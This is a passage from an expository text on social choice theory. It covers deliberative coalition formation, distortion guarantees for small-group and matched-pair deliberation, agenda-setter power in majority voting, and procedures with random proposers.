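Two coalitions are enough in a continuous space because people can adjust a proposal slightly to win over one more supporter. Yes-or-no projects don't allow small adjustments. Suppose none of three projects is currently funded, and five people have ideal points 100, 010, 110, 001 and 101, where 100 means funding only the first project. The first person is alone in backing 100, the second and third back 010, and the last two back 001. The first, third and fifth people all prefer 100 to funding nothing, but they belong to different coalitions. No two coalitions contain three people who would support the same plan, so all three coalitions have to negotiate together to form one larger than the existing pairs.

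*Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2022) shows that the number of coalitions that must negotiate together can grow exponentially with the number of projects. The formula matters only for very long lists, such as 271 projects, for which it gives about 30 million coalitions. The process can also be slow. With 10,000 people in a space of 10,000 dimensions, an unlucky order of two-way compromises can take hundreds of trillions of moves, although in a continuous space a well-chosen order takes at most n² + 1 moves for n people. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can quickly find the next compromise in every case, or even tell whether any list of projects would be better than the status quo for everyone. With ten projects, however, a computer needs to check only 1,023 plans.

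A more basic weakness is that wide support does not imply low social cost. In the association where three members want a $40 fee and two want $100, a $1 fee is closer to every member's ideal than no fee. The coalition behind it can include all five members, so the process may end there, with a social cost of 315. The social cost would be 320 with no fee and 120 with a $40 fee.

### A budget from three people

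One round of the budget bargaining that Goyal and colleagues study needs only three people. Two of them bargain, and the third person's ideal budget is used if they fail to agree. When the three people's median amounts for each project add up to more than the budget, the bargainers keep the spending they both want and cut the rest. Suppose the bargainers want to split the money 50–50–0 and 50–0–50 among three projects, and the third person wants 0–50–50. The median for each project is 50 per cent, for a total of 150 per cent. Both bargainers want 50 per cent for the first project, so they leave it there and cut the other two to 25 per cent each.

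The organiser could also choose any budget with the lowest total distance from the three ideals, without favouring the two bargainers. Goyal and colleagues prove that the distortion of this method is at most 1.80, whereas the bound for bargaining is 1.66. Random Referee, in which the third person chooses between the other two people's ideal budgets, can't guarantee a distortion below 2, because nobody can combine those budgets.

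In their worst known example for bargaining, 3,000 of the 5,200 voters want all the money for the same project, and the other 2,200 each want it for a project no one else wants. The shared project gets about 72 per cent of the budget on average, and the expected social cost is 1.38 times the minimum.

### People, effort and guarantees

| Procedure | People needed | What each person does | Guarantee |
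|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential deliberation, nine rounds | At most 19 | Usually one bargain over a whole plan | Expected cost at most 1.22 times the minimum on median graphs |
| Triads | Everyone | Several meetings, more in larger groups | Close to the minimum in large groups on median graphs, if the median of any three ideals is somebody's ideal |
| Iterative Local Voting | Many; about 200 per group in the experiment | One short edit | Minimum cost in the long run, if the cap suits people's preferences |
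| Coalitions | Everyone | Repeated comparisons with the status quo; some also draft proposals | The most widely supported change, if enough coalitions can negotiate together; no limit on social cost |
| One budget bargain | 3 | States an ideal budget; two people also bargain | Expected cost at most 1.66 times the minimum |

Triads are precise but need a lot of participation. In a group of 1,000, settling one yes-or-no question can take around 7,000 triads, so each person joins about 20 on average. Nine rounds of sequential deliberation, with two people in each, fill 18 places in total. Iterative Local Voting may need hundreds of people, but each can take part alone and at any time.

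## Using small-group discussion to compare listed options

Discussion can also help a group choose from a fixed list of options, because members can learn how much the choice matters to each of them. In Ye's hiring committee, X wins a majority vote because 50 members slightly prefer X, although the other 49 strongly prefer Y. Suppose the members instead meet in groups of three, and each group picks the candidate with the smaller total distance from its members. One strong supporter of Y outweighs two members who barely prefer X, so X wins only in groups made up entirely of X's supporters. Y wins in seven out of eight possible groups.

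If the strengths of preference were reversed, the ballots would be the same, but X would win in 88 per cent of the groups of three. Each group reports only the name of its chosen option, so the organiser learns about strength of preference without asking anyone to rate it numerically.

### Groups of two, three and four

Goel and colleagues study a procedure in which the organiser draws small groups at random and gives each group two options from the list. Option A beats option B if more than half of the groups choose A. The organiser repeats this for every pair of options and elects the option that wins the most contests (Copeland's rule). If each group ranks the whole list by total distance, the number of groups needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

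To work out the guarantee, take each voter's distance from A, subtract their distance from B, and divide by the distance between A and B. The result is the voter's bias towards B. It is 1 for someone exactly at B, 0 for someone indifferent and −1 for someone exactly at A. Let μ be the average bias and D the distance between the options. The average distance from A then exceeds the average distance from B by μD. Each voter's two distances add up to at least D, so the average distance from B is at least (1 − μ)D/2. It follows that

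cost of A ÷ cost of B ≤ (1 + μ)/(1 − μ).

The worst case for individual votes is a tie in which half of the voters are almost indifferent and the other half are exactly at B. The average bias is then 1/2, which gives the familiar ratio of 3. Groups of three would choose B in that case, because one person at B outweighs two people who hardly care. For A to win half of the groups, its supporters have to care more. In the worst known case, half of the voters are at B and the other half are three-quarters of the way from B to A. Two of A's supporters, with a bias of −1/2 each, balance one person at B, so the average bias is 1/4 and the ratio is 5/3. Goel and colleagues found by numerical optimisation that the average bias μ can't exceed 0.2501.

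A longer list weakens the guarantee, because the winner under Copeland's rule may lose to the best option. But the winner always beats or ties some third option that beats or ties the best one, so the ratio is at most 5/3 × 5/3, or about 2.78. That is lower than 3, the best ratio any deterministic rule can guarantee without discussion, and well below the 5 that Copeland's rule guarantees with individual votes.

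Pairs do less well. Suppose 70 of 100 voters are at A and 30 are at B. A pair with one person from each side is evenly split. If all such pairs settle on B, A wins only the pairs in which both people are at A. These make up just under 49 per cent of all pairs, so B wins overall, with a total distance of 70 instead of 30. A show of hands would have chosen A. The ratio of these totals can reach 1 + √2, or about 2.414, when about 71 per cent of voters are at A.

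With three or more options, the bound for pairs is 3 + √2, or about 4.414. Goel and colleagues show where it comes from by placing three options at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with 71 per cent of voters almost exactly at 1 and 29 per cent almost exactly at 2. If nearly tied pairs favour the worse option, half of the pairs prefer 0 to 2, and half prefer 2 to 1. The option at 0 then meets the condition that every Copeland winner meets, although its total distance from the voters is 4.414 times that of the option at 1.

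The side that cares more always prevails in this version of the model, which Goel and colleagues call averaging, but is only more likely to prevail in their other version, random choice. Under random choice, the chance that a group names an option equals the total bias of that option's supporters divided by the total bias on both sides, with every bias counted as positive. If a group has two of the committee members who slightly prefer X (a bias of 0.02 each) and one strong supporter of Y (a bias of 1), the chance that it names Y is 1/1.04, or 96 per cent.

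No deterministic rule that uses only the groups' choices can beat the lower figure in each range below. Copeland's rule guarantees the higher figure.

| Group size | Averaging | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.414 to 4.414 | 1.82 to 3.35 |
| 3 | 1.67 to 2.78 | 1.51 to 2.31 |
| 4 | no separate figure | 1.37 to 1.91 |

Pairs have a better guarantee when chance plays a part, because balanced pairs then can't all settle on the wrong option. In the example with 70 voters at A and 30 at B, each balanced pair is equally likely to name either option, so A wins in 70 per cent of pairs. With groups of four, the guarantee is 1.91, which is below the limit of about 2.11 for lotteries based on individual rankings.

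In both versions, the distortion approaches 1 as the groups grow, however many options there are. Under averaging, doubling the group size halves the excess over 1. This decline is slow enough that even with groups of nine, no deterministic rule that uses only the groups' choices can guarantee a distortion below 1.22.

### Why each group should not simply name its favourite

If every group can choose freely from all the available options, the guarantee can be as bad as it would be without any discussion. The same problem came up earlier with plans tailored to small groups. An organiser might still prefer to give groups a free choice, since that seems to use more of what their members know.

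Suppose there are 100 voters, and one common plan is at distance 1.01 from each of them. Each of the 161,700 possible groups of three has a tailored plan at distance 1 from the group's members and 3 from the other 97 voters. These distances are consistent. Any two voters belong to some group together, so they are at most 2 apart, and a plan that is 1 away from one of them can be 3 away from the other.

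All three members of every group slightly prefer their tailored plan to the common plan, so they name it without disagreement. The total distance from the voters is 3 × 1 + 97 × 3 = 294 for any tailored plan and 100 × 1.01 = 101 for the common plan, a ratio of 2.91. No method of combining the groups' answers can select anything better, because the groups named only tailored plans. The ratio approaches 3 as the population grows and the common plan's disadvantage of 0.01 shrinks. The same problem occurs with groups of five or ten if each possible group of that size has its own tailored plan.

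When the same groups compare the common plan with one of the tailored plans, only the group of three people the tailored plan was designed for prefers it. Even a group with two of those people has a total distance of 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 from the tailored plan, against 3.03 from the common plan. The common plan therefore wins in 161,699 of the 161,700 groups, and by the same margin against every other tailored plan.

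Full rankings from each group would work too. Every group would rank its own plan first and the common plan second, and Copeland's rule would elect the common plan. Plurality Veto would fail because no group ranks the common plan first. Goel and colleagues chose Copeland's rule partly for this reason, although it has a weaker guarantee than Plurality Veto when people vote alone.

The comparison succeeds only because someone put the common plan on the list. If the list had contained only tailored plans, the group would have chosen one of them, even after careful, focused discussion.

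The example also depends on having far more options than any real ballot. Free choice works well when the groups are large enough for the number of options. Goel and colleagues cite a proof by Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) that a random sample of voters who pick the option that is best for them as a group can come as close as desired to the best option for everyone, provided the sample grows with the logarithm of the number of options. That sample size is realistic for a citizens' assembly with a few hundred members, but too large for a good conversation. Goel and colleagues suggest drawing a sample of that size and splitting it into small groups that each compare two options.

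### Pairing people who disagree

Groups drawn at random waste some of their effort, because people who already agree have little to settle. *Deliberation via Matching*, in its version of April 2026, has the organiser seek out disagreement and keep the individual votes as well. For any two options A and B, the steps are:

1. Everyone votes for A or B.
2. The organiser pairs supporters of A with supporters of B until one side runs out. Nobody is in more than one pair.
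3. Each pair names the option with the smaller total distance from its two members.
4. An option's score is its number of votes plus w times the number of pairs that named it, where w is a weight that the organiser sets in advance.

In the hiring committee example with w = 1, the organiser can form 49 pairs, each with one person who slightly prefers X and one who strongly prefers Y. All 49 pairs name Y, which scores 49 + 49 = 98, while X has 50 votes. If the intensities were reversed, all the pairs would name X, and it would win by 99 to 49.

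Keeping the votes protects the group from the mistake that random pairs made in the example with 70 voters at A and 30 at B. The organiser can form 30 balanced pairs there, and even if they all name B, A wins by 70 to 60. The procedure also requires the committee to hold only 49 conversations, instead of the 4,851 it would need for every possible pair to meet.

With two options and w = 1, the winner's total distance from the voters is at most twice the other option's. The proof adapts the argument that linked the size of a majority to the possible loss. Suppose A wins, with a people voting for A, b people voting for B, and p pairs naming A. Let n = a + b.

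If the group chooses A instead of B, the total distance rises by at most (b − p)D. It doesn't rise for people who voted for A, or for the pairs that named A when each pair's two members are taken together. The remaining b − p people voted for B, and each of them is at most D farther from A than from B.

Next, the total distance from B can't be too small. Each person who voted for A is at least D/2 from B. The two members of a pair that named A have distances from A and B that add up to at least 2D, and at least half of this is distance from B, so together they are at least D from B. The total distance from B is therefore at least (a + p)D/2. Dividing the possible rise by this minimum and adding 1 gives

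cost of A ÷ cost of B ≤ 1 + 2(b − p)/(a + p) = 2n/(a + p) − 1.

For a plain vote, the bound was 2/s − 1, where s is the winner's share of the votes. The new bound replaces s with the winner's score divided by n.

It remains to show that a winning score is at least two-thirds of n. Suppose A wins with no more votes than B. The number of pairs is then a, so the two scores add up to n + a, and A has at least half of this. But A can't score more than 2a, even if every pair names it. So 2a is at least (n + a)/2, which means that a is at least n/3 and A's score is at least 2n/3. Suppose instead that A wins with more votes than B. The number of pairs is then b, so A's score is at least (n + b)/2, and also at least a = n − b. If b is at most n/3, then n − b is at least 2n/3. If b is larger, then (n + b)/2 is at least 2n/3. The ratio is therefore at most 2 ÷ (2/3) − 1 = 2.

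No deterministic rule can do better with this information. Ye proves this with three voters and two options on a line, A at −1 and B at 1. Ye compares two cases, both with the third voter at B. The first two voters are at A in the first case and halfway between the options in the second. They vote for A in both cases, breaking a tie in the second. When either of them meets the third voter, the pair names B, breaking a tie in the first case. The organiser sees the same votes and pair decisions in both cases, but A's total distance is 2 against B's 4 in the first case, and 4 against B's 2 in the second. Whichever option she picks, its total distance may be twice the other's.

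Choosing by lottery can lower the expected loss a little further. Ye considers a lottery in which each option's probability is proportional to its score raised to the power 2.84. Its expected distortion is about 1.523 with two options, and no lottery can guarantee less than 1.5. Under this lottery, the hiring committee would elect Y about 87 per cent of the time. Some members might find that hard to accept, since all 49 pairs had named her.

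With more than two options, equal weight for votes and pairs gives a guarantee of only 4. *Deliberation via Matching* lowers this to 3 by setting w to √3 − 1, or about 0.73, and using a different rule to pick the winner. The organiser converts the two scores in each contest into shares that add up to 100 per cent. An option can win if it meets one of two conditions against every rival:

- it has a share of at least 36.6 per cent against that rival, or
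- it has at least 36.6 per cent against some third option, which itself has at least 63.4 per cent against the rival.

At least one option always qualifies, and every qualifying option has a total distance at most three times the minimum. Without discussion, no rule that uses only two-way votes can match this guarantee, so discussion in pairs makes up for not collecting full rankings. No other choice of weight and threshold gives this procedure a guarantee better than a factor of 3.

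These settings suit long lists but not a choice between two options. Suppose 25 of 100 voters are at A, 75 are at B, and all the balanced pairs name A. Then A reaches 36.6 per cent and qualifies, although its total distance is three times B's. For two options, the organiser should use w = 1 and elect the one with the higher score.

It is still unknown whether pair discussions can guarantee a distortion below 3 for long lists. The example with three voters shows only that they can't guarantee a distortion below 2. Ye tried to close this gap by adding pair decisions to the matching test that Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah had used for individual rankings. Any option that passes the stricter test has a total distance from the voters of at most twice the minimum, but in some elections no option passes.

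The workload may matter more to an organiser than the remaining gap. With ten options, a member of a small committee could have to hold 45 conversations. A large electorate can spread the work by sampling, as it can with ordinary two-way votes.

### When discussion changes people's minds

All of these guarantees assume that discussion measures people's preferences without changing them. Ye writes that the two people in a pair combine the views they already have rather than persuade each other. *Deliberation via Matching* defends the assumption for large electorates by pointing out that only a small sample takes part, so the population's preferences would hardly change even if every participant changed their mind.

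Goel and colleagues also give a second interpretation of their random-choice model, in which members can change sides. Each member switches with a probability equal to the other side's share of the group's total bias, and the group then adopts the view of one member drawn at random. Each option's chance of winning is the same as under the first interpretation. In the group with two lukewarm supporters of X and one strong supporter of Y, the two supporters of X would very probably switch.

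People may be less willing to switch than that. If each member is only half as likely to switch, Y's chance in this group falls from 96 to 65 per cent. If nobody switches, a group of any size does no better than a single voter drawn at random. Goel and colleagues also model groups in which strong feelings count for less by replacing each bias with its square root. Y's chance is then 78 per cent. The guarantee for groups of three weakens from 2.31 to 2.98, and as groups grow, it falls only towards 2 instead of 1. So the benefit depends heavily on whether people who care little give way to people who care a lot.

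Deliberative Polls provide evidence that discussion changes preferences in a way that helps ordinary voting. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in moderated small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, compared participants' rankings before and after. They measured how close each group came to single-peakedness by finding the largest share of participants whose rankings all fitted one left-to-right arrangement of the options.

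This share tended to rise, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Participants seem to have come closer to agreeing on what the choice was about, such as cost against environmental protection, but they generally still disagreed about where on that scale the best option lay.

This makes majority cycles less likely, which makes the group's decision easier. If one option beats all the others in individual votes, Copeland's rule elects it, and its distortion is at most 3 instead of 5. The same reasoning does not apply to votes by pairs. In the example that produced the bound of 4.414, all the options lie on a line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked. An individual vote would elect the best option with 71 per cent support, and the problem arises only when random pairs replace individual voters.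 This is another reason to keep counting individual votes.

Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, questioned how far the benefit extends. They simulated groups whose members revise their rankings after hearing those of others and may be indifferent between some options. Discussion usually brought the rankings closer to a pattern that rules out cycles, but it tended to create cycles when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions. The simulated members followed fixed rules for revising their rankings, so the result is more a warning about stubborn groups than a forecast of how often discussion creates cycles. The calculations by Goel and colleagues also found that discussion does little good among people who barely respond to each other.

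People can also respond too much to others in their group. Goel and colleagues prefer small groups partly because of research on conformity, and they cite Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s as evidence that it starts in groups of about five. Asch's figures suggest that it starts in smaller groups. He asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after his accomplices, posing as participants, had all given the same wrong answer. One accomplice had almost no effect. With two, people gave the wrong answer 13.6 per cent of the time, and with three, 31.8 per cent. Adding more made little difference.

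Choosing a colleague or a budget differs from judging the length of a line, and in a real discussion the majority can give reasons. But a lone dissenter in a group of three still faces two people who agree with each other. In the hiring committee, the dissenter is the strong supporter of Y who meets two lukewarm supporters of X. If she keeps quiet, the group names X, and the discussion adds nothing to the vote. Matched pairs avoid this because each person faces only one opponent, though a confident speaker can still dominate a hesitant one.

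The bounds show how much an organiser risks if the pairs choose the wrong option. With two options and w = 1, the winner always has at least a third of the individual votes, even if every pair chooses wrongly. Its total distance from the voters is therefore at most 2 ÷ (1/3) − 1 = 5 times that of the better option. Suppose a third of the voters are halfway between A and B but lean slightly towards A, and the rest are exactly at B. If the people at B all give in to their partners, A ties with B and may win with five times B's total distance. A plain majority vote guarantees a ratio of at most 3. Adding discussions improves that guarantee to 2 if people weigh each other's concerns as the model assumes, but weakens it to 5 if they don't. The organiser can limit this risk by giving the pairs less weight. However, neither Goel and colleagues nor *Deliberation via Matching* tested the model on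 real pairs or groups, so she would have to choose the weight without knowing how often people behave as it predicts.

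## Deciding who proposes, in what order and for how long

If a group holds a contest between every pair of listed options, the order of the contests doesn't affect the result. Committees and legislatures usually follow a quicker procedure, in which they vote on one proposal against the current option, keep the winner and go on to the next proposal. The *agenda setter*, who may be a committee chair, a party leader or the official who prepares the papers, chooses the proposals and their order. Every change still needs a majority.

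The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that majority voting often can't settle on a plan that no other plan would beat. Suppose three council members are setting next year's budgets for parks and roads. Compared with this year, the first wants no change, the second wants $10 million more for parks only, and the third wants $10 million more for roads only. On a graph with parks spending on one axis and roads spending on the other, each member prefers whichever plan is closer in a straight line to their ideal. The plan now under discussion adds $3 million to each budget.

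| | Change to parks and roads ($ million) | Member 1's distance | Member 2's distance | Member 3's distance | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +3, +3 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| Vote 1 | +6, +6 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 2 and 3 |
| Vote 2 | +6, −5 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | 1 and 2 |
| Vote 3 | −5, −5 | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 1 and 3 |
| Vote 4 | +14, +14 | 19.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 2 and 3 |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one, but all three members end up much farther from their ideals than at the start. McKelvey's theorem applies when a decision has at least two dimensions and no option beats all the others, which is usual with several dimensions. The setter can then lead the group from any starting point to any outcome over a long enough series of votes.

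The theorem assumes that people treat each vote as if it were the last. Members 2 and 3 might reject the first proposal if they could see where it leads. In 1984, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that if voters have such foresight and the setter has to announce the whole sequence of proposals in advance, the setter can reach only outcomes that the starting option does not *cover*. An option x covers y if a majority prefers x to y and every option that beats x also beats y.

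This means the final outcome must beat either the starting option or another option that beats it, so the setter can use a chain of at most two majorities. Any two majorities share at least one member, so at least one person must prefer the outcome to the starting option. The council's foresighted members would therefore never end up with an extra $14 million for each budget, which all three like less than the current plan.

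### A setter who adapts to each vote

Few chairs have to commit to a list of proposals in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies an agenda setter who waits for the result of each vote before choosing the next proposal. The number of rounds is fixed, everyone takes later rounds into account, and the option that wins the last vote takes effect. The setter has no vote and can't make binding promises about later proposals.

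Their example has four options and three voters.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |
| Setter | w | x | y | z |

The current option is z, and all three voters prefer it to w, the option the setter wants. The setter has three rounds and proposes y, then x, then w. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, because two of the three voters prefer y to z, two prefer x to y, and two prefer w to x.

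Working backward from the last round shows why foresight doesn't help. In that round, if z is still the current option, the setter proposes y, the only option that beats it. If y is the current option, she proposes x, and if x is, she proposes w. With two votes left and y as the current option, the group will end up with x if it rejects x now, and with w if it accepts x. A majority prefers w to x, so the proposal of x passes. The rest of the table follows by the same reasoning.

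| Current option | Final outcome with one vote left | With two votes left | With three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

In the first round, then, voters are choosing between ending up with w, if they accept y, and ending up with x, if they keep z for now. Voters 1 and 3 both prefer w to x, so they vote for the proposal. They face the same choice in each later round and vote the same way. The setter could even propose w immediately, and these two would accept it, although they both prefer z.

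Voters 2 and 3 both prefer y to z, so keeping z would require one of them to vote against their own interests in the last round. Unless one of them can make a binding promise to reject y, everyone knows that z will lose to y.

A setter who had to announce her proposals in advance could get x but not w. She would propose x first and y second. Voters would accept x because the alternative is y, and x would then survive the second vote. So in this example, she does better if she can adapt her proposals as she goes than if she can commit to them in advance.

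Shepsle and Weingast's limit also depends on the winner of each vote going on to face the next proposal. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) points out that many legislative agendas, especially in the US Congress, work differently, and that some of these give the setter more influence even over voters who look ahead. Suppose the first proposal to pass ends the process, and the setter announces the order w, x, y. If the voters reject the first two, they will accept y over z. Knowing this, they would accept x in the second round, and so they accept w in the first.

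### Why more issues and side payments help the setter

Ali and colleagues call a decision *manipulable* if, for every option other than the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. They prove that with a finite number of options and no ties in anyone's ranking, the setter gets her favourite from every starting point if and only if the decision is manipulable. With *n* options, she needs at most *n* − 1 rounds.

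If the condition fails, she can get stuck. Suppose majorities in the example preferred x to w, x to z and w to y, with everything else unchanged. No option would then be better than x for both the setter and a majority. Starting from z, she would end up with x no matter how many rounds she had. She would do better with a fixed agenda. If she committed to proposing w first and y second, voters would accept w to avoid y. Without that commitment, they would reject w because they know she would propose x in the second round.

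When the options lie on a line, the median voter limits what the setter can do. No majority will vote to move further from the median voter's ideal point, so the setter can't improve on any option between that point and her own. In the residents' association, three members would ideally pay an annual fee of $40 and two would pay $100. If the treasurer controls the proposals, wants $100 and starts from a fee of zero, she can get $79 passed, because the three members slightly prefer it to no fee. She gains nothing from further rounds. If the fee is already $40, she can't raise it at all.

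This protection disappears with three or more dimensions. Ali and colleagues prove that if people prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal point in a straight line, the decision is manipulable for almost any arrangement of ideal points. In three dimensions, it is manipulable whenever no four of the ideal points, including the setter's, lie in the same plane.

The proof relies on small sideways steps. Suppose the current option is 10 units from the setter's ideal. A step of 0.1 at a right angle to the direction she wants increases her distance by only 0.0005, and she can make up for this with a tiny step toward her ideal. So she can step in almost any sideways direction to win votes. In two dimensions, there are only two sideways directions, and the voters may be evenly divided between them, with one voter in the middle. In three dimensions, the sideways directions form a plane, and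 at least one of them will almost always attract a majority.

Even when the voters' ideal points are close together and far from the setter's, she still gets her ideal, or very close to it, given enough rounds. But if the agenda is fixed in advance, the outcome must stay near the starting point, and the closer the voters are to each other, the less it can move. A setter who faces a one- or two-dimensional question can therefore gain by adding a third issue, even one on which the current policy is already what she wants.

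Side payments have a similar effect and need fewer rounds. Suppose three voters are dividing $90 in whole dollars, and each currently gets $30.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| After vote 1 | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 |
| After vote 2 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 |
| After vote 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 |

In each round, the setter takes one voter's share, uses a dollar or two to win over the others and keeps the rest. Foresighted voters know that if they reject the first proposal, the setter will have two rounds left and will reach the division in the third row. Voters 2 and 3 each get a dollar more in the last row than in the third, so they support her every time. Voter 3 even votes for a first proposal that gives them nothing, while voter 1 votes against getting $31.

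If the money can be divided finely enough, the setter can take everything in three rounds under any rule requiring at most a two-thirds majority. In general, with n voters of whom q must agree, she needs n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. If eight out of ten must agree, she needs five rounds. The result assumes that voters who are indifferent between the same two outcomes always break the tie in the same way. It does not hold under unanimity, because each voter can refuse to give up their share.

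When members also decide on public projects and can shift the costs freely, the setter gets every project funded and the voters pay for all of them, even though some may cost more than they are worth.

These results assume that the setter and the voters know everyone's preferences and reason correctly through every later round. Ali and colleagues cite studies finding that chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence over policy and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. These findings fit the theory, though a chair may also have influence for other reasons, such as expertise or seniority.

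### How a deadline helps the setter

The three-round example works because everyone knows which vote is last. Suppose instead that the process ends only when the setter proposes the current option again or loses a vote. From z, the setter can still get y, but she can't move the group past it. If the group accepted x, she would then propose w, which beats x. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so they reject x.

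With a deadline, the setter can credibly stop at x if she proposes it in the final round, because there is no time left to replace it. That threat makes the voters give way earlier. She gets y with one round, x with two and w with three, but only y again if the talks can go on forever. (The last result assumes that people's choices depend only on the current option and not on how the group arrived there.)

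Budgets for a particular year have a natural deadline, since nobody can negotiate last year's spending. Ali and colleagues conclude that where no deadline exists, a setter gains by inventing a reason for one. She doesn't have to announce the deadline at the start. When the group is dividing money by majority vote, it is enough if everyone learns of it three rounds before the end.

### The flying club

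In the 1970s, Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to keep and of what types. Preliminary meetings had reduced the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. The club planned to choose a fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine (1978) explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that they had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. The club used an agenda designed to lead it to one member's favourite fleet, and no other member knew this.

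The order of the questions can matter a great deal in such a meeting. Suppose nine members choose between a fleet of small planes (S), a fleet of large planes (L) and a mixed fleet (M). Four rank them S, M, L; three rank them L, M, S; and two rank them M, L, S. M is the Condorcet winner because it beats S by five votes to four and L by six to three.

If the chair first asks whether to have any large planes, five of the club's nine members say yes, and the club then chooses the mixed fleet over the all-large one. A chair who wants only large planes can instead start by asking whether all the aircraft should be the same size. If members vote for whichever answer includes their favourite, they say yes by seven to two. This eliminates the mixed fleet, and the all-large fleet then beats the all-small one by five to four, although only three members wanted it most.

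The four members who prefer small planes could prevent this by voting for a mixed fleet in the first round, but they would have to know how everyone else would vote in the second. This is easy with three possible fleets, but much harder with a few hundred in a single evening.

One meeting can't show what difference the agenda made, because the club might have chosen the same fleet if the questions had come in another order. Plott and Levine therefore followed it with laboratory experiments, first reported in 1977. They concluded that in some circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but that nobody yet knew how wide the range of such circumstances was or exactly what principles the influence depended on.

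### Drawing the proposer by lot

A group can do without a setter by choosing each proposer at random. Gersbach and Valkanova (2024), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, analyse a procedure with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the organiser draws one person at random to make a proposal, and everybody votes between it and the previous winner. Only the final winner takes effect.

People drawn early have a reason to propose the median voter's ideal point instead of their own. Suppose the members of a large association have ideal fees spread evenly between $0 and $100, there is no fee now, and two rounds remain. The first person drawn wants a $10 fee. A majority prefers whichever fee is closer to $50, so she could get $10 through the first vote. But the next proposer could then replace it with any fee between $10 and $90. A person who wants $85 would get $85, and one who wants more than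 $90 could get $90.

If she proposes $50 instead, it wins the vote and no later proposal can beat it. The average outcome is $50 in both cases, but proposing $50 involves no risk. Gersbach and Valkanova assume that a person's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, so large misses count heavily. Proposing $10 then gives her an expected dissatisfaction of about 2,347, compared with 1,600 for a guaranteed fee of $50, so she does better to propose the median.

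She has a reason to moderate her proposal only because of the assumption about squares. If her dissatisfaction were equal to the distance, as in the definition of social cost, she would expect to miss her ideal by $40 whether or not she moderated it. Gersbach and Valkanova acknowledge that the closer people come to weighing each extra dollar of distance equally, the more symmetric the population has to be for the result to hold.

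They prove that if ideal points are not spread too unevenly around the median, everyone drawn before the last round proposes the median, except perhaps people at one extreme. The median is certain to win in two rounds if either the current option or the first proposer is not extreme. Otherwise, it can fail only if every proposer before the last round comes from the extreme group. That group always contains less than half the population, so with six rounds the chance of failure is at most 1 in 32. The same proposals win if people vote for whichever option they like better, without looking ahead.

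The residents' association doesn't meet these conditions. Three members want a $40 fee and two want $100, so nobody wants less than the median, and the two who want $100 don't need to worry about the next proposer. Starting from no fee, they would propose $79 whenever they were drawn. But the fee would still settle at $40 as soon as the organiser drew one of the three members who want it. If she draws from all five members each time, the probability that the fee ends up at $79 is 16 per cent after two rounds and 0.4 per cent after six. A treasurer who controlled the proposals would get $79 every time.

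Gersbach and Valkanova leave decisions with more than one dimension to future research. The w, x, y, z example suggests that random proposers would still help there, though less. Suppose the three voters, chosen by lot, make the proposals instead of the setter. All three prefer z to w, so none of them would propose w or leave it in place in the last round. The group would therefore never end up with w, the outcome that the setter could force. But it could still end up with x, y or z, depending on the draw. If the last round begins with y, for example, voters 1 and 2 would replace it with x and voter 3 would keep it.

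A list of yes-or-no projects causes more serious trouble, because the best plan can lose to another plan, so proposing it no longer protects anyone. In the earlier example with five voters and three projects, funding everything was the best plan, but funding nothing could beat it. Suppose an early proposer gets the best plan accepted, and the last proposer is one of the three people who want a single project. That person can propose funding nothing, which wins and raises the social cost from 6 to 9. This happens three times out of five.

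Even when the options lie on a line, proposers have to know where the median is. The proofs assume a very large population whose distribution of ideal points is public knowledge. In a small committee, or where opinions are uncertain, a proposal might reveal something about what others want and change how members vote. Gersbach and Valkanova expect proposers then to aim for their best estimate of the median, and think reaching the true median may take more rounds.

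They suggest using the idea in citizens' assemblies. Two randomly chosen groups of citizens would each draft a proposal, and the assembly would choose one by vote and send it to a council or parliament.

### Order effects that nobody controls

The order can determine the outcome even if nobody chooses it for that purpose. *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation* (Chung and Duggan, 2020) models discussions in which people use arguments to compare positions. Each argument ranks all the positions, and the group replaces its current position if someone offers an argument for a different one.

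In their example, a group is buying a car and considers three arguments.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | Luxury sedan | Minivan | Sports car |
| Cost | Minivan | Sports car | Luxury sedan |
| Performance | Sports car | Luxury sedan | Minivan |

Chung and Duggan call a discussion *myopic* when any argument can be used at any time, whatever the group has already accepted. A group that starts with the sports car may move to the minivan because it uses less fuel, then to the luxury sedan because it uses even less. It may then return to the sports car because it is cheaper than the sedan, and move to the minivan because it is cheaper still. Performance can then take the group from the minivan to the sedan and from the sedan back to the sports car, where the cycle can start again and continue indefinitely.

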